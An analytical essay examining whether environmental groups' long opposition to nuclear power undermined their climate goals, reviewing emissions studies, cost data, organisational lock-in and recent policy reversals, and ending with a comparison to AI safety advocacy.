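They used figures from 1990 to 2014, divided into two overlapping fifteen-year periods. For each country and period, they averaged the nuclear and renewable shares of electricity over the first ten years, and carbon dioxide emissions per person over the later years. They then tested whether either share was associated with emissions, after allowing for income per person. They found lower emissions in countries with more renewable power, but no statistically significant link between nuclear power and emissions. Countries with a larger share of one source also tended to have a smaller share of the other.

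World Nuclear News' *Study claims nuclear plays minor role in cutting emissions* summarises Sovacool and Stirling's explanation that grids, lenders and regulators that suit a few very large plants do not suit thousands of small ones. Sovacool and Stirling acknowledge that they found correlations and cannot show what caused them, but they still conclude that countries wanting to cut emissions quickly should favour renewables over nuclear power.

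Fell, Gilbert and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear power and renewable energy are both associated with national decarbonization*, reached a different result from the same data sources. They first objected to how Sovacool and colleagues had interpreted their own results. The original estimate for nuclear power was also negative, meaning more nuclear power went with lower emissions. The estimate was not statistically significant, but only 30 countries had reactors, and a sample that small can easily miss a real effect.

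Fell, Gilbert and colleagues also objected to including very poor countries, where emissions are low because there are few cars or factories. The table shows their results for countries with reactors, from the preprint *Reply to “Differences in carbon emissions reduction between countries pursuing renewable electricity”* (2020). Each figure is the change in annual emissions, in tonnes per person, associated with a one-percentage-point increase in that source's share of a country's electricity. Standard errors are in brackets.

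| Countries and period | Nuclear | Renewables |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, 1990–2004 | −0.037 (0.026) | −0.072 (0.039) |
| 23 with incomes above $2,000, 1990–2004 | −0.072 (0.028) | −0.068 (0.039) |
| All 30, 2000–14 | −0.046 (0.023) | −0.067 (0.036) |
| 25 with incomes above $2,000, 2000–14 | −0.064 (0.024) | −0.064 (0.036) |

Leaving out seven countries nearly doubles the nuclear estimate for the first period, so either estimate is a weak basis for energy policy.

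Fell and colleagues' other test is better. They followed each country year by year and checked whether emissions from its electricity and heat fell when its nuclear share rose. This compares France with its own past rather than with Chad, so fixed features such as rivers or coal deposits can't distort the result. It also leaves out emissions from cars, which neither reactors nor wind farms did much to reduce in those years. Nuclear and renewable power were both associated with clearly lower emissions. The estimate for nuclear was 72 to 85 per cent of the estimate for renewables, depending on which countries they included. Stirling had insisted to an early critic that his conclusion rested on nuclear power's weaker association with low emissions, not on a threshold of significance. These figures support him a little, but the gap is small and far from showing that reactors fail to cut emissions.

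The evidence for crowding out has a separate problem, which Perez (2022), in *An attempt of reproduction of Sovacool et al.'s “Differences in carbon emissions*, explains with some simple algebra. If *N*, *R* and *F* are the nuclear, renewable and fossil shares of a country's electricity, they must add up to one. It follows that

*Var(F) = Var(N) + Var(R) + 2 Cov(N, R)*

where *Var* measures how much a share varies between countries and *Cov* is positive if two shares tend to be high in the same places. The nuclear and renewable shares can be positively related only if the fossil share varies more than the other two combined. A negative relationship is therefore what one would usually expect, even if no reactor ever prevented anyone from building a wind farm.

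Most of the renewable electricity in these data also came from dams. A large dam is a slow, centralised project, much more like a reactor than a solar panel, so the explanation about grids does not fit it. In Sovacool, Stirling and Perez's *A dialogue on examining datasets in the nuclear vs renewable energy debate* (2021), the original researchers reply that the importance of hydropower simply reflects history. Perez rightly answers that they then need another justification for applying the result to wind and solar power.

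Nuclear power could still crowd out renewables, because money that a government spends on a reactor is not available for wind farms. But this is an argument against building a new reactor, not for closing a finished one, since closing it does not recover the money spent building it.

### What new plants cost now

The case against new reactors has become much stronger since the 1970s. The most recent official assessment is *Climate and environmental impact of nuclear power* (May 2026), a report for the German Environment Agency by Pistner, Englert and colleagues. They accept that nuclear power's emissions are about as low as those of renewables, but object to its cost and slowness. They calculated the levelised cost of electricity (a plant's lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output) in euro cents per kilowatt-hour.

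| New plant | 2020 | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reactor | 15.0–19.2 (Europe) | 26.1–36.2 |
| Small modular reactor | – | 19.3–43.9 |
| Onshore wind | 2.4–7.7 | 2.0–6.2 |
| Offshore wind | 6.1–17.1 | 3.7–11.8 |
| Solar panels | 4.6–14.8 | 2.6–10.8 |

Small modular reactors are designs that manufacturers hope to make cheaply in factories. Pistner and colleagues based their estimates on actual projects, whose costs have far exceeded the manufacturers' forecasts. They estimate that a reactor takes eight years or more to build, with frequent delays, while onshore wind and large solar projects take less than five.

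At the 2020 prices, the money that buys one kilowatt-hour from a new European reactor buys four or five from onshore wind at the average world price, or about two at the top of the wind price range. In 2008, when solar panels were still expensive, the Sierra Club's energy director claimed a sevenfold advantage for clean energy. That figure is too high even now, but clean energy does now have a cost advantage.

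The report may overstate the cost of nuclear power relative to wind and solar. Its researchers work at the Öko-Institut, which people from the anti-nuclear movement founded in 1977. The steep rise in nuclear costs they project by 2030 reflects a small number of troubled projects, and Chinese builders have kept their costs well below Western ones. The wind and solar figures also leave out the cost of supplying electricity when there is no wind or sun. The cost gap narrows but does not disappear when backup is included, as in Lazard's 2024 estimates.

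Cheap government loans would help reactors a great deal, because construction accounts for 80 to 85 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity in Pistner and colleagues' figures. But wind and solar farms also cost a lot to build and little to run, and *Burden of proof* argues that comparing them with reactors is fair only if all three get equally cheap loans.

### The value of power on demand

Researchers who want to keep nuclear power as an option usually concede that wind and solar are cheaper per kilowatt-hour, but argue that eliminating the grid's last emissions would be harder without nuclear power. The Breakthrough Institute made this argument in *We Need Both Nuclear and Renewables to Protect the Climate*, an early reply to Sovacool and colleagues. According to a post on the blog Law in Action, excluding nuclear power could double or triple the average cost of electricity on a grid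 with almost no emissions. Without a clean source that operators can call on at any time, the grid would need a huge surplus of turbines, panels and batteries to get through long periods of low wind and sun.

Replacing a 1,000-megawatt plant for ten still, dark days would take 240 million kilowatt-hours of storage. Even at $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, the batteries would cost $24 billion, and they would sit idle for most of the year. Nuclear power is one solution, but dams, long-distance power lines and gas plants that capture their carbon can also help. The estimate of doubled or tripled costs depends on how many of these alternatives are available and how far battery prices fall.

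Pistner and colleagues add that reactors make poor backup for when the wind drops. Because nearly all the money goes into construction, a reactor that runs half as much produces electricity at nearly twice the cost. Reactors that run constantly can still reduce the amount of backup a grid needs.

Gas can fill the gaps in wind and solar power, and how much gas a grid needs largely determines whether building quickly or generating reliably matters more. A utility might be able to replace a gas plant with wind turbines in four years or with a reactor in ten. The turbines would start cutting emissions six years sooner but need some gas for calm days. If gas supplies a tenth of the electricity, the reactor needs 54 years of operation to make up for its late start. If gas supplies a third, the reactor needs only 12. The first wind farms on a grid need little extra backup, but the need grows as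 more are built. A country that still burns plenty of coal and gas should therefore usually build wind and solar power first, but it may later want reactors, which it would have to start planning years ahead.

### Closing a plant and not building one

The evidence is quite different for closing a reactor in 2011, not building one in 1980 and not building one in 2026, but critics and defenders often argue as if these were the same decision.

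Campaigning to close a sound, working reactor is very hard to justify for a group that wants to cut emissions. The cost and slowness of building new reactors are irrelevant to one that already exists. Germany's experience suggests that fossil fuels replace much of the lost output even while renewables are growing quickly. Exceptions include a plant that needs very expensive repairs, as San Onofre did, or one on a dangerous site. A group can also make a case for closure on a grid with almost no fossil plants left, but few grids have reached that point.

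In 1980 the alternative to a reactor was usually coal. Nemet's slides give a cost of $7,000 per megawatt-hour for solar electricity in the 1970s, more than thirty times the top of Lazard's range for new nuclear power today. Not building reactors was therefore bad for the climate. It is less clear that the groups defeated their own purpose, because they had little influence on most American cancellations and had not yet made the climate a priority. The movement of those years also helped start the Danish and German renewable industries. It is still unclear whether it did the climate more good than harm in the long run.

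In 2026 a climate group in Western Europe or the United States can reasonably oppose spending public money on a new reactor when wind and solar power would cut emissions sooner and for less money. That argument is weaker in countries with experienced reactor builders, such as China, or where good sites for wind and solar are scarce. It also doesn't justify a legal ban. A ban saves no carbon if reactors remain too expensive to build, and it will keep fossil plants running if reactors become cheaper or grids turn out to need them.

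## How opposition became part of group identity, and which groups gave it up

The fourth premise of the charge is that environmental groups kept opposing nuclear power after they had good evidence that this was raising emissions. By 2015, studies of San Onofre and the Tennessee Valley had shown fossil fuel plants replacing closed reactors, yet several large groups still wanted working reactors shut. Critics attribute this to lock-in, in which a group can no longer drop a position without harming itself, whatever the evidence. The groups reply that they have looked at the evidence and still disagree. Their press releases fit both explanations, but the history of how they formed, revised and sometimes abandoned their policies can help distinguish the two.

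### Members, donors and allies

A group can become more uniform without anyone changing their mind. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that organisations attract people who share their outlook and lose those who don't. Suppose 60 of a group's 100 members oppose nuclear power and 40 accept it. If 5 per cent of the opponents and 15 per cent of those who accept it leave each year, and newcomers have the same mix of views as the people who stay, the opponents' share will rise from 60 to 82 per cent in ten years.

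Nearly all members of Friends of the Earth probably opposed nuclear power from the start, because its founders had left the Sierra Club partly over Diablo Canyon. Schrepfer describes its environmentalism as more militant and evangelical than the club's, and someone who thought reactors were acceptable had little reason to join. The Sierra Club kept a wider range of opinion, but its *Bylaws Standing Rules* (2024) forbid members, leaders and staff to contradict its policies when speaking for it. Most organisations need a rule like that, though it can leave members unaware of how many colleagues have doubts.

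Donors may also keep a group from changing its position. The best-known claim of this kind concerns the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a large American group that works mainly through lawsuits and lobbying. According to Axios' *The left's nuclear problem*, Frances Beinecke, who then led NRDC, told the entrepreneur Steve Kirsch in 2014 that the group would lose donations if it backed nuclear power. The story comes from Kirsch and James Hansen, who both wanted NRDC to change its position. Beinecke didn't respond to questions and NRDC declined to comment, so this is weak evidence.

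Grant records are firmer evidence. Nisbet (2018) found that American foundations working on climate change had favoured renewables and energy efficiency over nuclear power. Bryce, in *Environmentalists Foolishly Go to War Against Nuclear Power*, cites figures from Nisbet's research showing that 19 foundations made 2,502 grants worth nearly $557 million between 2011 and 2015. The Sierra Club received almost $49 million, more than any other group. Bryce concludes that the groups ignore nuclear power's climate benefits because there is no money in them. But the foundations may have chosen groups they already agreed with, and the totals can't show who influenced whom.

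Donors can also weaken a group's opposition. By 2023 many had moved their money to climate work, and a campaigner quoted in the Las Vegas Sun said that funders with nuclear programmes had "left those fields entirely". That year NRDC closed its nuclear programme and laid off Geoffrey Fettus, its top lawyer in the field, according to SEJ's *Environmental Groups Cut Programs as Funding Shifts to Climate Change*. An anti-nuclear group complained in Beyond Nuclear's *NRDC funding squeeze eliminates its mission as a public watchdog* that donors were weakening the organisations that disputed the nuclear industry's climate claims. In 2026 NRDC took its first step to support an individual reactor. The layoffs may have removed the people most likely to object, although NRDC had already compromised over two nuclear plants in Illinois in 2016.

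A group can quietly let its own policy lapse, but its allies will notice if its name is missing from the next joint statement. The Climate Action Network speaks for many environmental groups at UN climate talks. According to Wen, who advised these groups on China for more than a decade, the network has long held that countries should phase out nuclear power and exclude it from climate finance. Wen describes avoiding comment on European and American nuclear policy to "stay at the table", then openly criticising Germany's phase-out at a 2022 meeting in Bonn, where an angry colleague replied, "what about our politics?"

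Wen now believes that climate activists' favoured solutions have done more damage than climate change, so the essay's broader conclusions deserve suspicion. Its account of self-censorship is more credible because it describes Wen's own behaviour. If others also censored themselves, the coalition looked more united than it was.

### Beliefs and past decisions

People also interpret new facts using ideas they already have. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani examined American news reports, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 until after Chernobyl. They sorted the coverage into "packages", each built around an idea about what was at stake. In the "progress" package, nuclear power was a technology a modern society had to develop. In "runaway", it was a force people could no longer control. In "soft paths", it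 belonged to a wasteful, centralised way of life, and the alternative was to use less energy and get it from the sun and wind.

A package lasts if people can fit unexpected events into it. After Three Mile Island, believers in progress could say that the safety systems had worked, since little radiation was released, while those who saw nuclear power as a runaway technology could say that the accident had nearly destroyed a city. Climate change fits easily into the soft-paths package as another symptom of using too much energy, since the package already calls for using less.

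That package shaped the Sierra Club's view of technologies that did not yet exist. The club's policy page, *Nuclear Power*, includes a 1986 resolution against developing fusion reactors for electricity "at this time". The directors cited radioactive tritium, high costs and the difficulty of dismantling the plants, and would accept research only if it didn't take money from "soft energy path" technology. They opposed fusion much as they had opposed fission, even though a fusion reactor can't melt down as a fission reactor can.

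Some opponents of nuclear power accepted coal as the alternative. Lorenzini (2016), in *Nuclear power*, quotes the economist E. F. Schumacher, whose *Small Is Beautiful* (1973) inspired many environmentalists. Schumacher thought smoke in the air was trivial compared with radioactive contamination. Lorenzini co-founded the reactor company NuScale and has an obvious interest in the argument, but the quotation supports him.

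People can become reluctant to reverse a decision because they made it themselves. The psychologist Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million of research money, learned that it had done badly, and then divided another $20 million between the two. On average they gave the failing division about $13 million, while students who were told that a predecessor had made the bad choice gave it about $9.5 million. People seem to invest more in a failing decision when they have to justify having made it.

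Staw's finding fits utilities that kept spending on half-built reactors at least as well as it fits their opponents. It could also explain why a lawyer who had spent twenty years trying to close a plant would not want to hear that gas had replaced it. But it is a poor explanation for half a century of opposition, because almost everyone who made the original decision has left, and their successors could have blamed them and dropped the opposition.

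Successors still have to please their colleagues, however. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, uses the term identity-protective cognition for people's tendency to judge evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed about 1,500 American adults the impressive credentials of a fictional scientist and an extract from his book on nuclear waste. In one version he wrote that burying the waste deep underground was safe, and in the other that it was too dangerous. People with egalitarian, community-minded values were more likely to consider him an expert if he said burial was dangerous, while people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom were more likely to do so if he said it was safe.

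Kahan thinks it makes sense for individuals to agree with the people around them, because one person's opinion of nuclear power has practically no effect on emissions but can lose that person friends or a job. An organisation whose members all reason this way can still end up with a policy that damages its own goal. Physics Today's *Pushing the greenies to confront their nuclear contradictions* describes a 2016 newspaper column that accused environmentalists of this sort of motivated reasoning. Kahan's results apply equally to the environmentalists' critics, since both kinds of participant judged the scientist by his conclusion.

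The political scientist Paul Pierson explained in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) why changing course can become harder over time. He used an example from probability theory. An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls eventually settles down, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Drawing red first raises the expected final proportion of red from 50 to 67 per cent, while drawing red on the hundredth turn raises it by only about half a percentage point.

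The more an organisation invests in what it already does, the more likely it is to keep doing it. A group that fights reactors hires lawyers who know licensing law, makes friends in towns near power stations and becomes publicly known for its position. Each campaign makes the next one easier, while a group that wanted to support a reactor would start with none of these advantages. Many American groups made such investments in the early 1970s, before any of them treated climate change as a priority. The same process would also keep a group loyal to a correct position, so it can't show that the groups were wrong.

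### The Sierra Club's conditions

The Sierra Club's board voted nine to four in January 1974 to oppose new reactors. According to the minutes that Lorenzini cites, the two scientists on the board voted against the policy because they expected it to cause more environmental damage from coal. The directors therefore knew that coal was the likely substitute, although nobody was yet counting its carbon emissions. The club's website dates the vote to 12–13 December 1974, but this is probably a mistake, because those days were a Thursday and a Friday. Every other board date on the page includes a Saturday, as 12–13 January did.

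The wording of the board's policy allowed it to end its opposition later, because it opposed new reactors "pending" three conditions. Hoffman (2001), in *Analysis of SC Director's statements, 1974 and 1987*, copied these conditions from the club's website. The current text has only two. The last column below suggests a test the board could have set for each condition.

| Condition | 1974 text | Current text | A possible test |
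|---|---|---|---|
| National and global policies to curb energy overuse and "unnecessary economic growth" | Yes | No | A limit on energy use per person |
| Resolution of the "inherent" problems of reactor safety, spent fuel and diversion to weapons | Yes | Yes | A maximum calculated risk of meltdown, and a working waste repository |
| Regulators able to guarantee the other conditions | Yes | Yes | An independent review of the regulator |

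The condition about growth reflects the concerns of a new generation of members who, according to Wellock, worried more about economic growth and technology than about preserving scenery. It was unrelated to how reactors work, so while it was in force, the club could not have accepted even a perfectly safe reactor until governments around the world had changed their economic policies. According to the club's website, the board amended the text on 10 September 2016, which is presumably when the condition was removed. The club continued to oppose reactors after its removal.

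Neither version includes a test for whether the conditions have been met, and neither specifies a figure for acceptable risk, a review date or who would decide. Hoffman, an activist who wanted a tougher policy, asked how the directors could ever have expected anyone to resolve an "inherent" problem, since such a problem is by definition inseparable from the thing that has it. In 1979, after Three Mile Island, the board added that the possibility of human failure made the risks unacceptable. No engineer can rule out human failure, so the club now had a permanent objection, even though its policy still contained the word "pending".

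The club could make more precise demands. In 1972 it called for some reactors to run at lower power and lower fuel temperatures until researchers had completed adequate safety studies. An inspector could at least have checked whether the limits had come down. California's 1976 moratorium was similarly specific about waste.

The Sierra Club's board readopted the policy on 18 May 2024. In a resolution published by the club, the committee that recommended this wrote that the problems of safety, waste and weapons "have not been addressed". It did not discuss any of the changes regulators had made to reactors since 1974, including the new rules on emergency cooling and fires, or explain why they were inadequate. It also argued that subsidies for nuclear power take money from wind and solar. That is a better argument, but neither condition concerns subsidies, so meeting both would not necessarily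 end the club's opposition. The committee also dated the policy to 1970, although the board had twice refused to oppose nuclear power in 1972.

Activists within the Sierra Club had pressed for the readoption. The club's Iowa chapter proposed a resolution to "ramp up" the opposition, and the council of club leaders passed it in September 2023 by 30 votes to 8, with six abstentions. The resolution called nuclear power "a false climate solution" and urged the club to work to replace existing reactors quickly with renewables and energy efficiency.

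### Exceptions to the policy

The club has sometimes been more flexible in practice. In June 2016, as Dawid relates, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was debating whether to stop pressing for existing reactors to close before their licences expired. In *The Sierra Club Still Opposes Nuclear Power*, the club's executive director, Brune (2016), denied that it had softened its position and called nuclear power "a bridge to nowhere". Green, in *Manufacturing dissent*, an article in the anti-nuclear journal he edits, dismissed the newspaper's report as propaganda.

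That December the club's Illinois chapter, NRDC and the Environmental Defense Fund supported a state bill that kept two nuclear plants open. Irfan (2016), in *Under Trump, some enviros softening to nuclear, gas, CCS*, notes that all three had opposed earlier versions of the bill and had backed the closure of some reactors in other states. NRDC's *Illinois Energy and a Note on Nukes* quotes a description of the deal under negotiation that summer, in which Exelon, the owner, would be paid for the plants' zero-carbon electricity and the state would do more to promote renewables and efficiency.

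Seven months later the leaders of the club's energy programme issued rules for deals like this. *Clarifying Sierra Club policy and protocols related to nuclear subsidies and bailouts* (Mann and Simons, 2017) made opposition to subsidies and licence extensions the default. A chapter that wanted an exception had to submit a memo covering uranium mining, radioactive emissions, waste, catastrophic accidents and environmental justice. The club's anti-coal campaign and its anti-nuclear team would each give an opinion, and Mann and Simons would usually decide. If they allowed an exception, the chapter had to say "early and often" that the club opposed nuclear power. The rules did not require a chapter that wanted to close a reactor to report on what would replace it.

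They wrote in the memo that renewables were increasingly ready to replace nuclear power without gas, but later wrote that the club increasingly had to balance the urgency of closing reactors against the harm to communities where plants would burn more coal and gas instead. This is the best evidence for the fourth premise, because by 2017 senior staff recognised that closures could increase fossil fuel use and still wanted every reactor closed as soon as possible. Yet the procedure for exceptions shows that the club hadn't completely ignored the evidence.

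In January 2016 the Sierra Club (2016) also added new gas plants to the list of energy sources it opposes, citing its goal of ending fossil-fuelled electricity by 2030. This answers the accusation that the club preferred gas to nuclear power, but it makes closing reactors harder to justify. Reactors generate nearly a fifth of American electricity, and any wind and solar farms used to replace them would not be available to replace coal and gas.

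### Groups that changed their position

The Finnish Greens left the government in 2002 and again in 2014 because it backed new reactors. At their conference in May 2022, they adopted a programme that accepted nuclear power as a sustainable energy source. The programme also supported longer lives for existing reactors and easier licensing for small modular ones. A group within the party interested in science and technology had argued for such a change for years.

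Events had weakened the older objections. Finland's long-delayed new reactor at Olkiluoto had started supplying the grid in March 2022, and a permanent underground repository for spent fuel was under construction nearby. The Sierra Club's policy had demanded this sort of progress on waste without defining it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February had made imported fuel look much riskier. MPR News' *Why even environmentalists are supporting nuclear power today* (2022) lists climate change, unreliable grids and fears about national security after the invasion as reasons why environmentalists around the world were changing their minds.

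In March 2026, NRDC acted in support of Duane Arnold, a 615-megawatt nuclear plant in Iowa. The plant closed after a windstorm damaged its cooling towers in 2020, and its owner, NextEra, plans to restart it by early 2029 to help power Google's data centres, according to Iowa Public Radio (2026). NRDC's president, Manish Bapna, said in Axios' *AI power demand cracks resistance to nuclear power* (2026) that the group had never before acted in support of an individual nuclear plant.

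NRDC's position was less bold than news reports made it sound. In *Rising Demand, Real Choices*, NRDC supported only the transfer of the plant's licence to NextEra. It would not take a final position on the restart until regulators had reviewed the plant's safety, and it described its long-held concerns about nuclear power as "unchanged". Kelley (2026), in *Environmental group backs ownership plan at former Palo nuke plant*, reports that Kit Kennedy, who helped write NRDC's comments to the regulator, said the group did not want data centres to run on coal or gas.

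The concern about coal was realistic. NRDC noted that coal generation in Iowa had risen by 32 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Duane Arnold would produce about 4.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year if it ran 90 per cent of the time. At the IPCC's median emission rates, getting that electricity from coal would add about 3.9 million tonnes of emissions a year, and getting it from gas about 2.3 million. NRDC can claim little credit if the plant reopens, because Google's 25-year contract pays for the restart.

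The Sierra Club's Iowa chapter took a different view of the same plant. Its legal chair criticised how regulators were bringing closed reactors back into service, and he was already in court over the Palisades plant in Michigan (CUNY, *NextEra plots Iowa nuclear comeback amid regulatory friction AI demand doubts*, 2025). Both groups want to cut emissions and had access to the same figures on Iowa's coal.

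In October 2026 members of the Green Party of England and Wales voted to drop the party's commitment to phase out nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *Green Party drops nuclear phase-out policy* (2026) reproduces the old and new wording. The old policy grouped nuclear power with coal and waste incineration. The new one still puts wind and rooftop solar first, but lists nuclear fission among the other low-carbon sources. The members also deleted a promise of an immediate ban on nuclear fuel shipments.

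Carla Denyer, the Green Party's energy spokesperson, said she would keep existing plants running but look very carefully at the cost, speed and environmental effects of new ones. Three years earlier she had said that nuclear power was "not going to help us out" in the climate emergency, according to the *Guardian* report reprinted in nuclear-news' *Green party drops longstanding opposition to nuclear power* (2026). The party's leader, Zack Polanski, had compared investing in new reactors to "creating a fax machine". Eugene McCarthy of Greens for Nuclear, a group that supported the motion, said the party's MPs could now support extending the life of the Sizewell B reactor and still reject a new project that was poor value. The vote doesn't commit the party to backing any new reactor, and the change may not appear in its next manifesto.

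### The case against the reversals

Andy Stirling, whose research on nuclear and renewable power Fell and colleagues had challenged, called the English vote "completely irrational" and asked why anyone would spend scarce resources on less effective ways to cut emissions. Later in October, 39 campaigners and academics signed an open letter against the change, including Mike Childs of Friends of the Earth, Doug Parr of Greenpeace UK and Jonathon Porritt, a former co-chair of the party. The signatories argued that reactors take so long to develop and build that choosing them means burning fossil fuels for longer (nuclear-news, *Climate scientists and campaigners round on English Greens over nuclear U-turn*, 2026). They also warned that nuclear sites were increasingly vulnerable to military attack, cyberattack and the effects of climate change.

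The letter's argument about speed is reasonable for new reactors in Britain, but it doesn't apply to Sizewell B, which has been running since 1995. The security argument does apply to working plants, and fighting around the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine has made it harder to dismiss, though informed people can disagree about how much it should count. However, most of the letter's reported arguments are against something the party had not decided to do.

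On 13 November, 100 groups released a statement at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. They asked governments to reject the pledge a coalition of countries made at the 2023 conference to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. They also called for an end to public subsidies and climate finance for nuclear power. nuclear-news' *Nuclear Power Is Not a Climate Solution; Instead, It Is a Problem!* (2026) lists all the signatories. About a quarter are Japanese. Many are named for their opposition, such as No Nukes Asia Forum and Women Against Nuclear Power, and would have to become different organisations to change their position.

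Several branches of Friends of the Earth signed, but Greenpeace, WWF, the Sierra Club and NRDC did not. The Sierra Club had readopted its policy only two years before, and Greenpeace UK's chief scientist had just signed the open letter. Nearly 300 groups had signed the 2008 statement, but different organisers approached different groups, so the lower count is not evidence that the movement has shrunk by two-thirds.

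### Telling lock-in from honest disagreement

A group that is right should keep its view for fifty years, so persistence alone proves nothing. A better test is whether the group's stated reasons fit the decision in front of it. Someone who opposes new reactors because they are slow and expensive can consistently want to keep working ones, but someone who gives the same reasons for closing a working reactor probably has another motive. Mann and Simons had a relevant point about cost, because some old plants were losing money and their owners were asking for subsidies. But that is a reason to compare the subsidy with other ways of cutting the same emissions, and their list of requirements didn't include that comparison.

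A group may also keep its conclusion while replacing its reasons. The Sierra Club dropped the condition about economic growth and later stressed subsidies. Reasonable people can do this too, since someone with four reasons for a view can lose one and still have three. The fall in the price of wind and solar power also gave opponents a better argument than they had in 1974. The pattern is more worrying when a group ignores new evidence against its conclusion. In 2024 the Sierra Club's committee mentioned the low price of renewables but not the studies of what had replaced closed reactors.

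Another good sign is that a group says in advance what would change its mind. NRDC came close at Duane Arnold by tying its final position to the outcome of a safety review. The Sierra Club's conditions looked like such a commitment, but they had no tests attached. This test also applies to supporters of nuclear power, few of whom say what cost overrun or accident would persuade them to give up on new reactors.

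The best evidence would be staff members' private opinions, which an anonymous survey could collect. If many privately favoured keeping reactors open but said nothing, as Wen did, that would point strongly to lock-in. The eight votes against the 2023 resolution suggest some dissent among the Sierra Club's leaders, but people tend to hide dissent in a recorded vote in front of colleagues. ANS's *Generation Atomic to Sierra Club* reports that Hansen, the climate scientist Ken Caldeira and others signed an open letter urging the club to reconsider, which shows what some outsiders thought but not what members thought.

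On this evidence, opposition to new reactors in Britain or the United States is mostly sincere, reasoned disagreement. The Sierra Club's opposition to working reactors looks much more like lock-in, and the fourth premise holds for that part of its policy from 2017 at the latest. The whole charge against the club for those years holds only if the club also caused closures after 2017, when cheap gas was already making many American reactors unprofitable.

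### What the reversals had in common

None of the three groups had to say it had been wrong. All of them still preferred renewables and accepted nuclear power as an addition. NRDC described its concerns as unchanged, and Denyer called the new policy an "evolution". Staw's experiment suggests why this makes it easier to change position. People cling to a failing decision mainly when they have to justify having made it, and they have less to justify when their group can change its policy without condemning its past.

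Groups found existing plants easiest to accept because objections about construction didn't apply and it was easy to identify the fossil fuel that would replace them, as it was in Iowa. Supporters of nuclear power had also organised inside the Finnish and English parties, so members could argue for a change without leaving. In the Sierra Club, activists had organised against nuclear power, which may be why its leaders hardened their position when they voted.

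The groups also moved when opposition was becoming politically harder to maintain. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 61 per cent of Americans supported nuclear power, one point below the record, according to Axios. Canary Media reports that several states led by Democrats had recently relaxed their restrictions on new reactors. Parties that hope to govern and groups that negotiate with regulators are affected by such changes sooner than organisations that answer mainly to their own activists. Three cases can't establish this as a rule. But the studies of San Onofre and the Tennessee Valley were more than a decade old when the English Greens voted, so new evidence alone is unlikely to explain the timing.

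## The comparison with AI safety, premise by premise

Environmental groups took about half a century to begin reversing their opposition to nuclear power, and several writers have asked whether the AI safety movement is making a similar mistake. Some of them compare nuclear power to AI itself, which they see as a useful technology that activists want to stop out of fear. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, instead compared it to the research that might make AI safe.

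### Ngo's two scenarios

In 2023, during a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI, Ngo described two ways the AI safety movement might develop. In one, it becomes the community that knows the most about the latest models. Talented young researchers join because its members spend their time experimenting with them, and when the public demands regulation, governments can hire people who understand the technology. In the other, the movement comes to resemble environmentalism. It reaches more people but alienates experts, and members prove their commitment through despair and boycotts. Ngo knew people who hesitated to pay for ChatGPT, and a friend of his had been told in AI safety circles that AI researchers were "worse than Hitler".

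He argued that environmentalists often block some of the most valuable work on climate change, including nuclear energy. Safety advocates might likewise block alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. His examples were interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), scalable oversight (helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves) and adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave). Rules that kept researchers away from the most capable models could largely stop this research, even though nobody would set out to do that.

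Ngo's version does not depend on a substitute like coal. If advocates obstruct useful safety work, AI becomes more dangerous even if no rival builds anything.

Ngo admitted that he had caricatured both futures. He too wanted AI development to go more slowly, and he asked advocates to limit these harms rather than stop campaigning. He disclosed that he worked at OpenAI after another user asked him to.

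Many of the replies were critical. One reversed the scenarios, suggesting that the expert community might achieve too little, or draw more talent into building powerful AI, while a mass movement might win national laws, international cooperation and huge sums for research, as climate campaigners had. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at getting money into renewables. He thought alignment research was harder to speed up, because progress is harder to measure, lack of money is less of a constraint and the problem changes faster.

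A former organiser of FridaysForFuture, the school climate strikes, thought the environmental movement had done more good than harm but called its stance on nuclear power "dumb". Others said Ngo was offering a false choice, since a movement could accept what activists got right and reject the rest.

The most important disagreement was about timing. One critic described two research programmes, one making AI more capable and the other making it safe, and argued that disaster follows if the first finishes before the second. Another added that solving alignment too early does no harm, so it is reckless to push ahead without knowing which problem is easier. Ngo replied that nobody knows which is easier. He also doubted that a society could base its laws on the distinction, because researchers disagree about which work belongs to which programme. Alignment researchers would never finish anything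 if they had to prove that their work did not make AI more capable.

His evidence that advocates were turning against useful research was thin. Besides the anecdotes, he cited one commenter who thought interpretability had no rigorous link to long-term safety and would help companies advertise their products as safe. This is evidence that the attitude exists, but not that it has stopped any research.

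### Nuclear power as a warning to regulators

In *Don't Snuff Out the Data-Center Boom* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* opinion column, Meigs likens opponents of data centres to the German Greens who opposed nuclear power. He argues that both groups combined specific worries, which facts could answer, with a vague fear of technology and capitalism. Most of his argument is about lost prosperity, which isn't evidence that AI safety advocacy is self-defeating, because its advocates may accept that loss. But he also claims that the United States is better placed than its competitors to manage AI's dangers. If so, an American slowdown could defeat the advocates' own purpose.

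A cruder version of the comparison is that over-regulation killed nuclear power and will kill AI next. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, who works in the energy industry, had heard this on podcasts and tried to spell out what it would mean for AI. Governments would keep changing the rules, companies would have to abandon training runs halfway, AI would become too expensive to compete with human workers, and lifting the rules later would not help because the skilled people had left. The contributor found this scenario hard to believe. Another, who had studied nuclear policy, thought that activists had deliberately pursued over-regulation and that it had played a huge part in nuclear power's decline, but he also listed slow growth in demand, fragmented utilities and deregulated electricity markets as causes.

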